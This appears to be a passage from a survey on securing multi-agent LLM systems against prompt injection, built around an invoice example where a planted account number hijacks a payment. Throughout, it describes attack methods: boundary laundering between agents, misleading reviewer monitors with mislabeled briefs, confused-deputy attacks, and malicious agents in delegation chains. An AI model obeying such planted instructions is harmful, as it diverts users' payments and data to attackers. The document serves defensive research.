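Suppose the accounts department adds a reviewer modelled on auto mode. The manager writes, "Pay invoice B, €7,200." The reviewer has the user's original instruction, which sets a limit of €5,000 and asks the agents to check with the user about anything else. It should therefore deny the brief, even if the brief claims that the user has approved the payment. According to Anthropic's documentation, a boundary the user states remains in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent believes a condition has been met.

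The check is weaker if the manager writes, "Pay the attached matched invoices." The reviewer doesn't receive the worker's report, so it has no amount to compare with the limit. The payment call includes the €7,200, but by then the specialist's conversation contains the manager's brief instead of the user's sentence. A harness could avoid this by requiring an amount in every brief.

There is some evidence that auto mode can judge amounts. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on a task in which a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice. Auto mode allowed the correct new amount, 1,200, and denied payments of 0 and 0.01. The notice was not part of its input, so it probably rejected the wrong amounts because they were implausible as rent. An invoice for €7,200 is plausible, so the reviewer would have to rely on the user's limit.

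Invoice C is harder because its €3,900 is under the limit and the user did not name an account for any of the invoices. Without the files or the worker's report, the reviewer cannot distinguish the attacker's account from the genuine one on invoice A, since the agents supplied both numbers. Anthropic accepts this drawback of removing tool results. If an agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A strict reviewer would hold up both invoices, while a lenient one would let both through.

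Claude Code also scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. The scan might catch the note on invoice C, but it could miss it because suppliers also send genuine notices about new accounts.

The reviewer would do better with access to the company's supplier records. Claude Code lets developers attach a note to a tool result, and the reviewer reads the note as information from the application. A program could look up each supplier and, if the account didn't match, add "This account differs from our records." The reviewer would then have a reason to stop invoice C and not invoice A, although the program would have done most of the checking.

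### When the reviewer trusts the brief

The main objection is that a reviewer can make the same mistake as the specialist. If the harness presents the manager's brief as a user message, the reviewer checks the payment against the manager's order and finds a match. This is how He and colleagues misled a reviewer, even though it had rated the action as high risk.

Sharma and colleagues found something similar in auto mode. They usually made the agent propose a test action by putting an instruction in its system prompt. When they put the instruction in the user's input instead, auto mode allowed every action they tried. That is reasonable if the user really wrote the instruction, but it means an instruction falsely labeled as the user's can get an action past the reviewer.

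The check at delegation is meant to deal with this problem by examining the brief before its label changes. But if that check misses something, later checks inside the subagent still rely on that brief.

Supporters of a reviewer can reply that the fault lies in the reviewer's input. The harness receives the user's messages directly, so it can keep a separate copy and give the reviewer only those messages as evidence of what the user wants. The brief would appear as the manager's words, however many agents had passed the task along. When the specialist tried to pay invoice B, the reviewer could compare the €7,200 with the user's own limit. This would require a change to the harness but no new training.

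A separate copy would also solve a problem with long conversations. Anthropic warns that auto mode can stop applying a user's boundary when the harness shortens the conversation and removes the message that stated it. The company recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

The closest test of this reply used Permission Assistant, another reviewer in the study by Sharma and colleagues. Its classifier received the user's request and the proposed action, but not the agent's conversation. It allowed the correct rent payment and denied three wrong versions. No agent delegated to another in this test, so it shows that a reviewer can work with this input but not how well it would handle a misleading brief.

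Verified messages can still contain an outsider's words. If the user pastes a supplier's email into the request, the harness will correctly record that the user sent it, and the reviewer may mistake the supplier's instructions for the user's. The user's request may also leave out a detail the reviewer needs. With invoice C, the reviewer would see what the user typed but still not know that the account number came from a tampered file.

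## The case for tracking the origin of every message in code

The attacker's account number on invoice C looks like any other, so neither the payments specialist nor a reviewer can reject it by reading it. But the harness handles every message. It opens the invoice file for the worker, carries the report to the manager and builds the specialist's input, so it could record at each step that the number came from an outside document. On another view, therefore, the trust boundary belongs in ordinary code that keeps this record and applies fixed rules to it.

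Rules that code enforces by tracking each message's origin hold even when an attacker has fooled every model in the system. Training and review make a successful attack less likely, but the attacker can reword the planted text until one version gets through. Rewording doesn't affect a program that checks where text came from and ignores what it says. For example, if no account number from an invoice may reach the payment tool, the program blocks the transfer however persuasive the planted text is. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) argues that critical uses such as banking and medicine require guarantees of this kind.

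The record would also preserve the origin of each text. The harness drops this information when it builds a new input, as He and colleagues found.

### The integrity rule

The underlying rule is older than language models. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, deals with sabotage, a problem that military rules about secrecy did not cover. A database of transport routes may be harmless for anyone to read, but a falsified copy could ruin logistics in an emergency. Biba gave every program and file an integrity level and proposed several policies for using the levels. The low-water mark policy is the closest to what an agent system needs:

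- When a program reads a file, the program's level falls to the file's level if that is lower.
- A program may change only files at or below its current level.
- A program may call only programs at or below its current level.

Under this policy, information can never gain integrity, however many programs copy it. Once a program has read file 1, its integrity level is no higher than file 1's. It can write to file 2 only if file 2's level is no higher than its own, so the copy cannot have a higher level than the original. The same is true of every later copy.

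For briefs, the rule is that a message takes the lowest trust level among its pieces, and no handoff may raise it. Using the order from He and colleagues, tool < user < system-effective, a message *m* with pieces *p*₁ to *p*ₙ has the level

L(*m*) = min{L(*p*₁), …, L(*p*ₙ)},

and its level after a handoff, L′(*m*), must satisfy L′(*m*) ≤ L(*m*).

A manager's message can depend on parts of its input that it didn't visibly copy. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, so Costa and colleagues give the model's output the lowest trust level of anything in that input. They mention newer methods that try to identify the messages that influenced an answer, which could justify giving it a higher level.

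### A brief for invoice C

Suppose the manager writes, "Invoice C matches a purchase order and is under €5,000. Pay €3,900 to this account," and adds the attacker's number.

| Part of the brief | Where it came from | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The order to pay matching invoices under €5,000 | The user's request | User |
| The match with a purchase order | The worker's report | Tool |
| The amount | The invoice, through the worker's report | Tool |
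| The account number | The planted note, through the worker's report | Tool |

The lowest level among the brief's pieces is tool, so the whole brief is at the tool level. The harness is not allowed to deliver it as a user message, and a payment tool that accepts only user-level orders rejects it. But the brief for invoice A has the same kinds of pieces from the same sources, so the tool rejects the genuine payment too.

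Once the manager has read the worker's report, everything it writes is at the tool level, including a brief about an unrelated task. The last part of Biba's policy would also prevent it from calling the specialist if the specialist had a higher level. The MITRE study describes this policy's behavior as "rather disagreeable", because a program can lose access to files it needs by reading others, and can recover only by starting again. Biba considered lowering the level of files as well as programs, but warned that everything could then sink to the lowest level in use. An accounts department that applied the rule this strictly would be safe from invoice C, but it would be unable to pay any invoices.

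### Letting outside data into a payment

A usable system needs defined ways for outside data to contribute to an action. One way is to restrict the data to a typed field. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, so a policy can accept it from an untrusted document. Typed fields work less well for account numbers, because an attacker's account number can also be well formed and pass the type check.

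The harness should therefore ignore the account number on the invoice and fetch the supplier's account number from a trusted source, the company's own records. But the lookup needs the supplier's name, which also comes from the invoice. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, a tool's result inherits the labels of its inputs, so even a genuine account number would count as untrusted if the harness found it with an untrusted name. The designer has to write an explicit exception, for example for names on the company's list of suppliers. An attacker could then influence which real supplier the company paid, but could not add a new payee.

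A tighter design would start from the company's purchase orders. For each open order, the worker would answer only whether a matching invoice had arrived, and the supplier, amount and account would come from company records. The €3,900 for invoice C would then go to the real supplier. The records would need the protection of Biba's rule about changing files, so that no agent that had read an invoice could edit them.

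Suppliers do change banks, however, so someone must sometimes accept a new account. The harness can show the user the account number and where it came from, then record the user's answer directly. The number then gains authority because a principal granted it, not because an agent passed it on. The approval should cover only that account and that payment. A manager agent's claim that the user has agreed would not raise the number's authority.

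### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a study that extends the system, and later work on several agents describe a process with five steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that contains every tool call the task may need.
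2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores what the tools return in variables, whose contents the planning model does not see.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others.
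5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

For the accounts department, the program might read the folder, extract the details of each invoice, pay those that match a purchase order and are under €5,000, and ask the user about the rest. If a note on invoice C contained an instruction to email out a copy of the company's accounts, the program would not follow it, because it has no step that sends email. The €5,000 limit is also safer in the program than in a prose brief, because no later summary can drop the comparison, so invoice B goes to the user. If the planning model left out the comparison when writing the program, though, the tags would not reveal the mistake.

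A program has what security researchers call control-flow integrity if it can follow only paths that trusted instructions set in advance. Outside text can still influence which of those paths the program takes, but it cannot add a new kind of action. An invoice, for example, can affect whether the program pays it or asks about it.

An attacker can still redirect a payment when the program is fixed in advance, because the plan already includes the payment and only the account number has to change. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, showed the same weakness in a CaMeL agent that controlled a house. The owner asked it to let in their daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID, and CaMeL carried out the planned steps with that ID instead of the daughter's.

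Preventing this depends on the policy check in the last step. A policy for the payments tool could require that the account number come from the supplier records, which would block the payment to the attacker. A similar rule for the house would have kept out the attacker, but also the daughter, because her ID was available only in the message.

CaMeL's main test was AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, with attacks planted in the tools' output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure there than defenses that filter the available tools, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after that text.

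### How FIDES labels what an agent reads

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. Its planner chooses one step at a time and reads results as they arrive, like an ordinary agent, so it does not need a complete program in advance. Every message and value has two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. A combination of two pieces of data is untrusted if either piece is, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result.

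When part of a tool's result would lower the planner's integrity label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use the name in later tool calls without reading the contents. To learn something about the contents, it can question a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a type such as yes or no. It can also open the variable, but everything it writes afterwards has the lower label.

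A policy engine checks each tool call before it runs. The basic rule permits an action with consequences only if the decision to act and all the action's arguments are trusted. A more specific rule for sending messages requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the body. A payment rule could likewise require a trusted payee but allow an untrusted payment reference. The planner might still try to pay the account in the variable from invoice C, but the policy engine would see that the account is labeled untrusted and block the call.

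Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using the benchmark's most effective attack against that model. An ordinary planner allowed 152 successful injections, and FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scorer recorded three successes, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was genuine.

With labels and policy checks added, the ordinary planner also allowed no genuine injections, so the security came from the checks. The variables mainly helped the agent finish more of its work under them. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever the benchmark planted an attack in it. A company would have to label its own data without knowing where the attacks were, and a wrong label on the supplier records would let a false account through.

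### When one protected agent briefs another

Both systems were designed for one agent with one user. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when a manager and its specialists each run CaMeL separately. A user asked the manager to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One specialist could read the applicant database, and another could send Slack messages and emails. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

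The manager and the database specialist followed the same programs with and without the attack. But the manager's program inserted the summary, including the planted instruction, into the brief for the messaging specialist. That specialist's planning model treated the brief as its user's request and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The system as a whole departed from its plan even though each agent kept to its own, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering.

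They also proved that the problem can arise in any system where agents call one another as tools, provided it has at least two agents and one tool that returns outside text. If the manager has the tool, a user can request a task in which the manager reads the text and writes the worker a brief that depends on it. If the worker has the tool, it can return the text to the manager, which can use it in a second brief to the same worker. In both cases, outside text helps determine the worker's plan. The proof shows only that some requests break the guarantee.

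Protecting each agent separately is still useful. Another attack used public data to try to make a database agent also search a private database. It failed in all five trials because it depended on changing the plan of the agent that read the data, which CaMeL prevents.

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy proposed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, splits every brief into a message in ordinary language, which the specialist's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which the model can use but not see. The interpreter rejects a brief if the message depends on anything a tool returned, and the variables keep their tags when they pass to the specialist. For example, the manager's message might be "Pay the invoice described in the variables", with the amount and account number supplied as variables. When the specialist's program calls the payment tool, a policy check can still trace the account number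 to the invoice.

The researchers built their test set, MultiAgentDojo, from AgentDojo by giving each environment a manager and dividing its tools among two to four specialists. In the banking version, as in the invoice system, one specialist reads files and another makes payments. They ran 949 attacks on each model under each arrangement.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
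|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The last two columns differ by about nine attacks in 4,745, all of them boundary laundering. The table also provides little evidence about the newest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed, and cite a public competition in which attackers beat every leading model tested. The better evidence for multi-CaMeL is that its rule removes the route the attacks used.

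The tests used no policies about data, so they measured only whether an attack could add actions to the plan. If an attacker had put a false account number into a payment the user had requested, the payment would have gone through.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also report a finding by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter can miss the influence of data that determines which branch of a program runs. Suppose a program sets a variable to "urgent" and changes it to "normal" unless an invoice contains a request for immediate payment. If the invoice contains that request, the program skips the change, and the variable may keep a trusted tag even though the invoice determined its value. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw, so its guarantee depends on a more careful interpreter than the one the researchers used.

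### Rules about routes between agents

SEAgent, the framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, was designed for systems with several agents. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy determines what is allowed, regardless of what individual agents try to do. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases. A tool call adds a link from the agent to the tool, a result adds a link back, and a message adds a link from the sending agent to the receiver.

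Each tool has attributes such as the kind of action it performs, how sensitive that action is and whether its results have been checked. Agents are either trusted or unfiltered. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies, which can allow the call, deny it or ask the user. One policy denies a call if a path leads from an unfiltered agent, through any number of other agents, to a tool whose sensitivity is above low.

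Ji and colleagues tried this policy on a web search agent with hidden instructions to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent, acting as a confused deputy, obeyed and called its unlocking tool. SEAgent traced the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the tool and blocked the call, without relying on the lock agent to detect the misuse.

A separate policy denies paths from a tool that returns unchecked external content to a sensitive tool that changes something. With suitable labels, this would block the payment for invoice C, because the path runs from the file through the worker, manager and specialist to the payment tool. It would also block the payments for A and B, which take the same path. The company could change the policy from "deny" to "ask", but SEAgent then offers the user the option to always allow the same pattern. If that exception applied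 to the route regardless of account number, a user who chose it for invoice A would also allow the payment for C.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an ordinary agent and never against SEAgent. Attacks also never succeeded against SEAgent on an extended version of InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 labelled tools, but they succeeded against the ordinary agent about 7% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of attack. These figures cover only attacks through text that tools and databases return. For attacks between agents, Ji and colleagues offer only case studies, such as the smart lock. They also ran a larger benchmark with several agents, but it measured performance and used no labels or policies.

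*SafeFlow* (2026) describes a similar graph for several agents, with a record of untrusted influences attached to each task, message, tool event and agent's state. It targets harmful requests whose parts look harmless to each agent, so the monitor must combine the parts to detect the harm.

### Fixing the order of agent calls

ControlValve, which Jha, Triedman and colleagues proposed in 2025, restricts which agents may run and in what order. It builds a graph of the calls a system permits, adds rules for when each call is appropriate, and blocks all other calls. Three of its developers, Jha, Triedman and Shmatikov, also worked on the attack in which false error messages led managers to run harmful programs. If a user asks only what a file contains, the graph can leave out the agent that runs code, so a false error message cannot cause that agent to run.

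The invoice system is harder to protect this way, because the payments specialist has a legitimate place in the graph. The worker reads invoice C, the manager receives the report and the specialist pays, all in the permitted order. The fake notice that demanded a small fee to unlock a file could also lead to a payment in that order, unless a rule for the call allowed payment only for matched invoices. ControlValve would be more useful with a separate check on the origin of the payee.

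### What has to cross the handoff

The harness has a different job at the handoff in each system.

| System | Built for | What the harness must do when a manager briefs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | One agent | Keep tool results out of the message and pass them separately with their tags |
| FIDES | One agent | Give the brief the manager's current label and pass hidden variables with theirs |
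| SEAgent | One or several agents | Add a link from the manager to the specialist in the shared graph |
| ControlValve | Several agents | Check that the manager may call this specialist at this point |

The entry for FIDES is inferred from its design, since Costa and colleagues did not test it with several agents. FIDES normally treats a user's message as trusted. If a harness presented the manager's brief to a FIDES specialist as a user's message, the specialist would treat the untrusted account number as trusted, just as the separate CaMeL agents did with the planted instruction. FIDES allows other labels for an opening message, so the extension needs no new kind of label, but the harness has to pass the correct label from the manager to the specialist.

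SEAgent already records messages, but agents can also influence one another without sending any. If the worker saved its report to a shared file and the manager opened it later, the graph as Ji and colleagues describe it would contain two tool calls with no link between them. To link them, the harness would have to store the report's origin with the file.

Multi-CaMeL currently assumes that each specialist has one manager and starts with an empty conversation. A specialist that remembered earlier jobs could bring outside text from one of them into the next, so the harness would have to keep the old labels or clear the conversation. Peters-Gill and colleagues have not extended their guarantee to agents that contact each other freely, as those in ServiceNow's product could. If the agents belong to different companies, each would also have to rely on the other's harness to label messages accurately.

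## The case for permissions that shrink at each delegation

A limit on permissions can work even when a harness has labelled a message wrongly. If the payments specialist holds only the authority that this user granted for this task, it can trust the planted note completely and still be unable to pay the attacker, because the payment service checks its permissions whatever its reasons for paying. On this view, permissions should set the trust boundary and shrink whenever one agent delegates to another.

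The same limit covers honest mistakes, stopping the payment for invoice B whether the manager forgot the €5,000 limit or the specialist misread it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that structured limits on an agent's resources hold even when someone has tricked the model, because ordinary software enforces them. They consider instructions in everyday language useful guidance but too ambiguous to serve as the limit itself.

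### Who sent the brief and what the user allowed

Authentication confirms who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. A digital signature provides authentication. The manager signs its brief with a secret key, and the specialist uses the matching public key to confirm that the manager sent the brief and that nobody altered it on the way.

Suppose the worker's report misleads the manager into signing an order to pay €3,900 for invoice C to the attacker's account. The signature is valid because the manager wrote the order, so a specialist that checks only the signature will make the payment. But the user wanted to pay a supplier and never authorised a payment to the attacker, who had tampered with the file.

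Signatures are still necessary because without them any agent could pose as the manager. In an example from South and colleagues, a hospital's agent sends claims to an insurer's agent. If the insurer's agent cannot verify the sender, an impostor can submit false claims in the hospital's name.

### The rule for each handoff

Let *A*ᵢ be the set of actions that the agent at step *i* may take or pass on, and let *G*ᵢ be the set it tries to pass on. The next agent receives only the actions in both sets:

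*A*ᵢ₊₁ = *A*ᵢ ∩ *G*ᵢ.

An intersection contains only what is in both sets, so *A*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ᵢ. However many handoffs follow, the last agent holds only permissions that the user granted at the start. A misled manager can still pass on too few permissions, but trying to pass on more than it holds has no effect. If the user granted a maximum of €5,000 and the manager enters €10,000, the specialist's maximum is still €5,000.

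The rule has to cover permissions that an agent may pass on but not use. The manager in the invoice system has no payment tool, so if the rule covered only actions the manager could perform itself, the specialist would receive no authority.

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) states a similar rule for agents that create subagents. Each subagent has a role and may access only the resources that role allows. The paper reports that a standard installation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, broke this rule by giving subagents access to resources their tasks did not require. The fault also appeared with models from five other vendors, which suggests that it lies in the framework.

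Their rule is weaker than the intersection in one respect, because it limits a subagent by its role rather than by its parent's permissions. A worker without payment permissions would gain them through a subagent if it could create one with the payments role.

### A grant for the three invoices

For the user's request, the grant could contain four conditions.

| Condition | What the user grants the manager | What the manager grants the specialist |
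|---|---|---|
| Payee | Accounts on the company's approved list | The same |
| Amount | At most €5,000 per payment | The same |
| Period | This month | The same |
| Further delegation | Once, to the payments specialist | None |

The specialist attaches its grant to each payment, and the payment service checks every condition before it sends any money.

- **Invoice A:** The €4,800 is within the limit and the account is on the list, so the payment goes through.
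- **Invoice B:** The service refuses to pay €7,200, even if the brief falsely claims that the user approved it. The harness can then ask the user, who may issue a separate grant for this one payment.
- **Invoice C:** The €3,900 is within the limit, but the attacker's account is not on the list, so the service refuses.

The result for invoice C depends on the list containing account numbers. If the list contained only suppliers' names, the attacker's account could pass under the real supplier's name.

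Intersection also works less well for totals than for conditions on a single payment. If the user capped the month's payments at €8,000, two specialists who each received that cap could together spend €16,000, even though neither had a higher limit than the manager. To enforce the cap, the payment service would have to keep one running total of all payments made under the original grant, or the manager would have to divide the €8,000 between the specialists.

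### Credentials that only become narrower

Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The Tymshare user could type the billing file's name but could not have handed over a capability to write to it, because the user had no such right. Similarly, an account number in a note would be useless without permission to pay that account.

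A macaroon, a kind of credential that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets each holder add conditions without contacting the issuer. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can practically recover the key. The payment service keeps a secret key *K* and issues a credential with the identifier *id*. The codes are

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*) and *s*ⱼ = HMAC(*s*ⱼ₋₁, *c*ⱼ),

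where *c*ⱼ is the *j*-th condition. The manager might receive a macaroon limited to €5,000 per payment, add "only to the supplier on invoice A" and pass on the new code. The specialist can add further conditions, but it cannot remove the manager's, because that would require the previous code. The payment service knows *K*, so it can recompute the whole series and check that every condition holds. Each new condition can only reduce what the credential allows, as the intersection rule requires.

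Anyone who obtains a plain macaroon can use it, so a condition should tie it to a particular agent. As another precaution, *AI Identity* (2026), a study of standards for AI agents, describes a vault that keeps the real credentials and gives agents only references to them. The credentials never appear in an agent's input, so the agent cannot leak them.

Many companies already use OAuth 2.0, a standard through which a user can, for example, let a calendar service read an itinerary from an airline. According to *AI Identity*, OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to consent and that delegation stops after one step. Developers who apply it to agents unchanged end up giving the agent either the user's own token or a broad, permanent key. In both cases the company can no longer hold anyone accountable for what the agent did.

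An extension called token exchange supports longer chains. An agent presents its token to an authorisation server and asks for a new one for the next step. The new token can name the user on whose behalf the request is made, the specialist as the current actor and the manager as an earlier actor. This record can later show who took part, but it does not limit anyone's authority. The standard treats earlier actors as information only and leaves the server to decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one.

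*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes adding agent identities and checks on delegation chains to OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The services that receive the tokens would still need to support these additions.

### Turning the user's sentence into a grant

Users write requests, not lists of permissions, so South and colleagues propose that a language model turn the request into structured rules, which the user reviews and corrects. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to two other tokens, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent. The delegation token can state the limits on the task and when the permission expires.

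Translation can lose conditions, just as a brief can. The user in the example said "under €5,000", but the grant above allows "at most €5,000", which includes an invoice for exactly €5,000. It also omits the matching purchase order, which the payment service could check only with access to the company's orders. South and colleagues warn that users may miss such errors, especially in long policies, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write a policy that is too broad. To reduce that risk, the harness should create the grant before the manager reads any outside text.

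South and colleagues give an example of delegation between agents that is close to the invoice system. A project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes in ordinary language what the user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with a structured version, such as permission to read only the amounts and supplier names in one set of transactions. Either the user or the project management agent then approves it. If the project management agent has been misled, it could approve an excessive permission that it had requested itself, so only the user's approval, or an automatic comparison with the user's original grant, enforces the intersection rule.

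South and colleagues also see a legal benefit. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be responsible for an act that an outsider reasonably thought its agent was allowed to perform. They cite a case that Air Canada lost after denying liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. A signed grant would let a bank check the specialist's actual authority instead of relying on appearances. Their paper proposes a design but does not test how well it works.

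### Controlling which agents may make contact

A company may also want to decide which agents can brief the payments specialist at all. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and tested a system for this purpose. Each agent belongs to a registered human user, who writes a contact policy stating which other agents may approach it and how many one-time keys each may have. A central service, the Provider, stores the policies and public keys. In the invoice system, contact would work as follows:

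1. The manager asks the Provider for access to the specialist.
2. The Provider checks the specialist's contact policy and, if the manager has keys left, releases one.
3. The two agents use the key to agree on a shared secret. The specialist then issues a token that works only for the manager, expires at a set time and covers a limited number of requests.
4. The manager attaches the token to each request, and the specialist checks it.

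Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks on SAGA, including impersonation, stolen tokens and contact without permission. SAGA blocked seven. In the eighth, a malicious agent held a valid token, and SAGA let it communicate until the token ran out.

A shorter token limits this damage but costs more time. If *m* is the number of requests and *Q* the number that each token covers, the added time is

(*r* + *c*) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉,

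where *r* is the time for a round trip to the Provider and *c* the time for the cryptography. With *Q* = 10, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between about 28 and 365 seconds, so even much shorter tokens would be affordable.

SAGA would keep the worker from approaching the payments specialist directly, which would prevent the kind of recruitment AppOmni demonstrated on ServiceNow. It would not stop the payment for invoice C, because the manager is on the specialist's contact list and its token contains no payee or amount. Syros and colleagues argue that limits on the number of requests also protect against attacks like Triedman and colleagues' false error messages. But the attacker behind invoice C needs only one request, so SAGA would have to be combined with a grant like the one above.

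The design also depends on the Provider following the rules, which Syros and colleagues assume it does. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), a follow-up to SAGA, notes that the Provider both keeps the registry of agents and enforces their contact policies. A corrupted Provider could therefore give false information about an agent and let that agent contact others in violation of their policies.

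### Long chains of delegation

In a longer chain, more agents can pass on a mistake without examining it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate follows without question. They argue that current AI agents comply with almost anything that does not break a firm rule, so a small misunderstanding can travel down a whole chain. Their proposals include making agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person, and adding stricter safeguards for irreversible actions such as financial trades.

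The payments specialist would find nothing ambiguous in an order to pay invoice C, so the safeguards would help it more than a habit of questioning would. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, lists permission handling among the nine parts of the framework by Tomašev and colleagues, and says they leave its implementation open.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, November 2026) measured what one malicious agent can do in a chain without a manager. Each agent does part of the task, chooses the next agent and writes a brief for the remaining work. The researchers used an existing system, AgentNet, with four agents that each held some of the facts needed for the answer. They ran 20 tasks five times for each attack and chose the malicious agent at random.

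| Attack on the answer | Success with GPT-6.1 Sol | Success with Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Return a wrong answer to the user | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrite the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Tell another agent to return a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Pass on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Tamper with the record of finished work | 43% | 56% |

These rates include only runs where the work reached the malicious agent and the system would normally have answered correctly. The work reached that agent in about 70% of runs with GPT-6.1 Sol. Other attacks multiplied the amount of text the models processed by up to 7.7 and the running time by up to 3.2. An agent that asked another for its stored memories obtained up to 94% of the relevant past tasks.

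Most of these attacks would succeed even if every agent stayed within its permissions. As Laws and colleagues point out, authorisation limits what an agent may do but does not ensure that it does its job faithfully. In the invoice system, a compromised worker could falsely report that invoice A has no purchase order, and the supplier would go unpaid without any agent exceeding its permissions.

Their defence is a signed record of the whole chain. The user signs the original task, a list of agents allowed to work on it and a deadline. Each agent then signs a message containing its result, the remaining work and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous message. Changing an earlier message would change its hash and break the chain. Agents also reject a message if the user's list or deadline has changed, so no agent can widen the list, but none can narrow it either. The payments specialist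 would receive the user's own signed request, which it lacks in the invoice system.

After the task, an auditor checks the signatures and a language model reads the record to identify the malicious agent. Across 13 kinds of attack, the agents blamed by the auditing system included the malicious one 98% of the time on average. For four of these kinds, the signature checks caught the attack during the run but could only narrow the blame to two agents.

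The 98% figure is a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers told the model that exactly one agent was malicious and required it to name one. The study therefore cannot show how often the auditor would accuse an honest agent. An audit after the event would also be too late to stop a payment, though it could help the company find out which agent had gone wrong.

### Permissions that follow conduct

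A fixed grant treats an agent with a long record of good work the same as one that started today. The rival idea is to let permissions rise and fall with a trust score. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, give each agent five scores, covering its factual reliability, behaviour, adherence to its role, accountability to others and compliance with institutional rules. Frequent checks update the scores, and failures count more than successes. If an agent passes a share *ρ* of its checks and each failure counts *ω* times as much as a success, its score settles at

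*T* = *ρ* / (*ρ* + *ω*(1 − *ρ*)).

With *ω* = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks scores 0.75, and one that passes 30% scores about 0.13. The combined score stays close to the lowest of the five individual scores, and poor factual reliability lowers the others. An agent keeps a permission only while its combined score and any individual scores that the permission requires are high enough.

One objection is that an attacker can behave well until the agent has earned enough trust. Nipu and colleagues simulated this with an agent that passed about 90% of its checks for 80 steps, after which its factual reliability fell to 30% while its behaviour stayed agreeable. The system withdrew the agent's high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later. A score based on behaviour alone would never have triggered the withdrawal.

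This answers the objection only if a check can detect the change. The simulation contained no language models, and it supplied the failed checks directly. An attacker's agent that passed every check until it made the harmful payment would keep a high score, and even a delay of three steps leaves time for that payment.

The speed of the response also suggests that the threshold was close to an honest agent's normal score. Under the update formula, three steps would lower the expected factual score only from 0.75 to about 0.68, yet this was enough to bring the combined score below the threshold of 0.55. Honest agents might therefore lose permissions quite often, but Nipu and colleagues do not report a rate.

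Trust scores also fit the invoice system badly because none of its agents is malicious. The worker may have read a thousand invoices correctly before it reaches invoice C, but that record doesn't show whether the account number in that file is right. A score is safer as one more condition on the grant. A low score could then suspend the specialist's permission to pay, but a high one could never add a payee or raise the €5,000 limit.

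### Standards and official guidance

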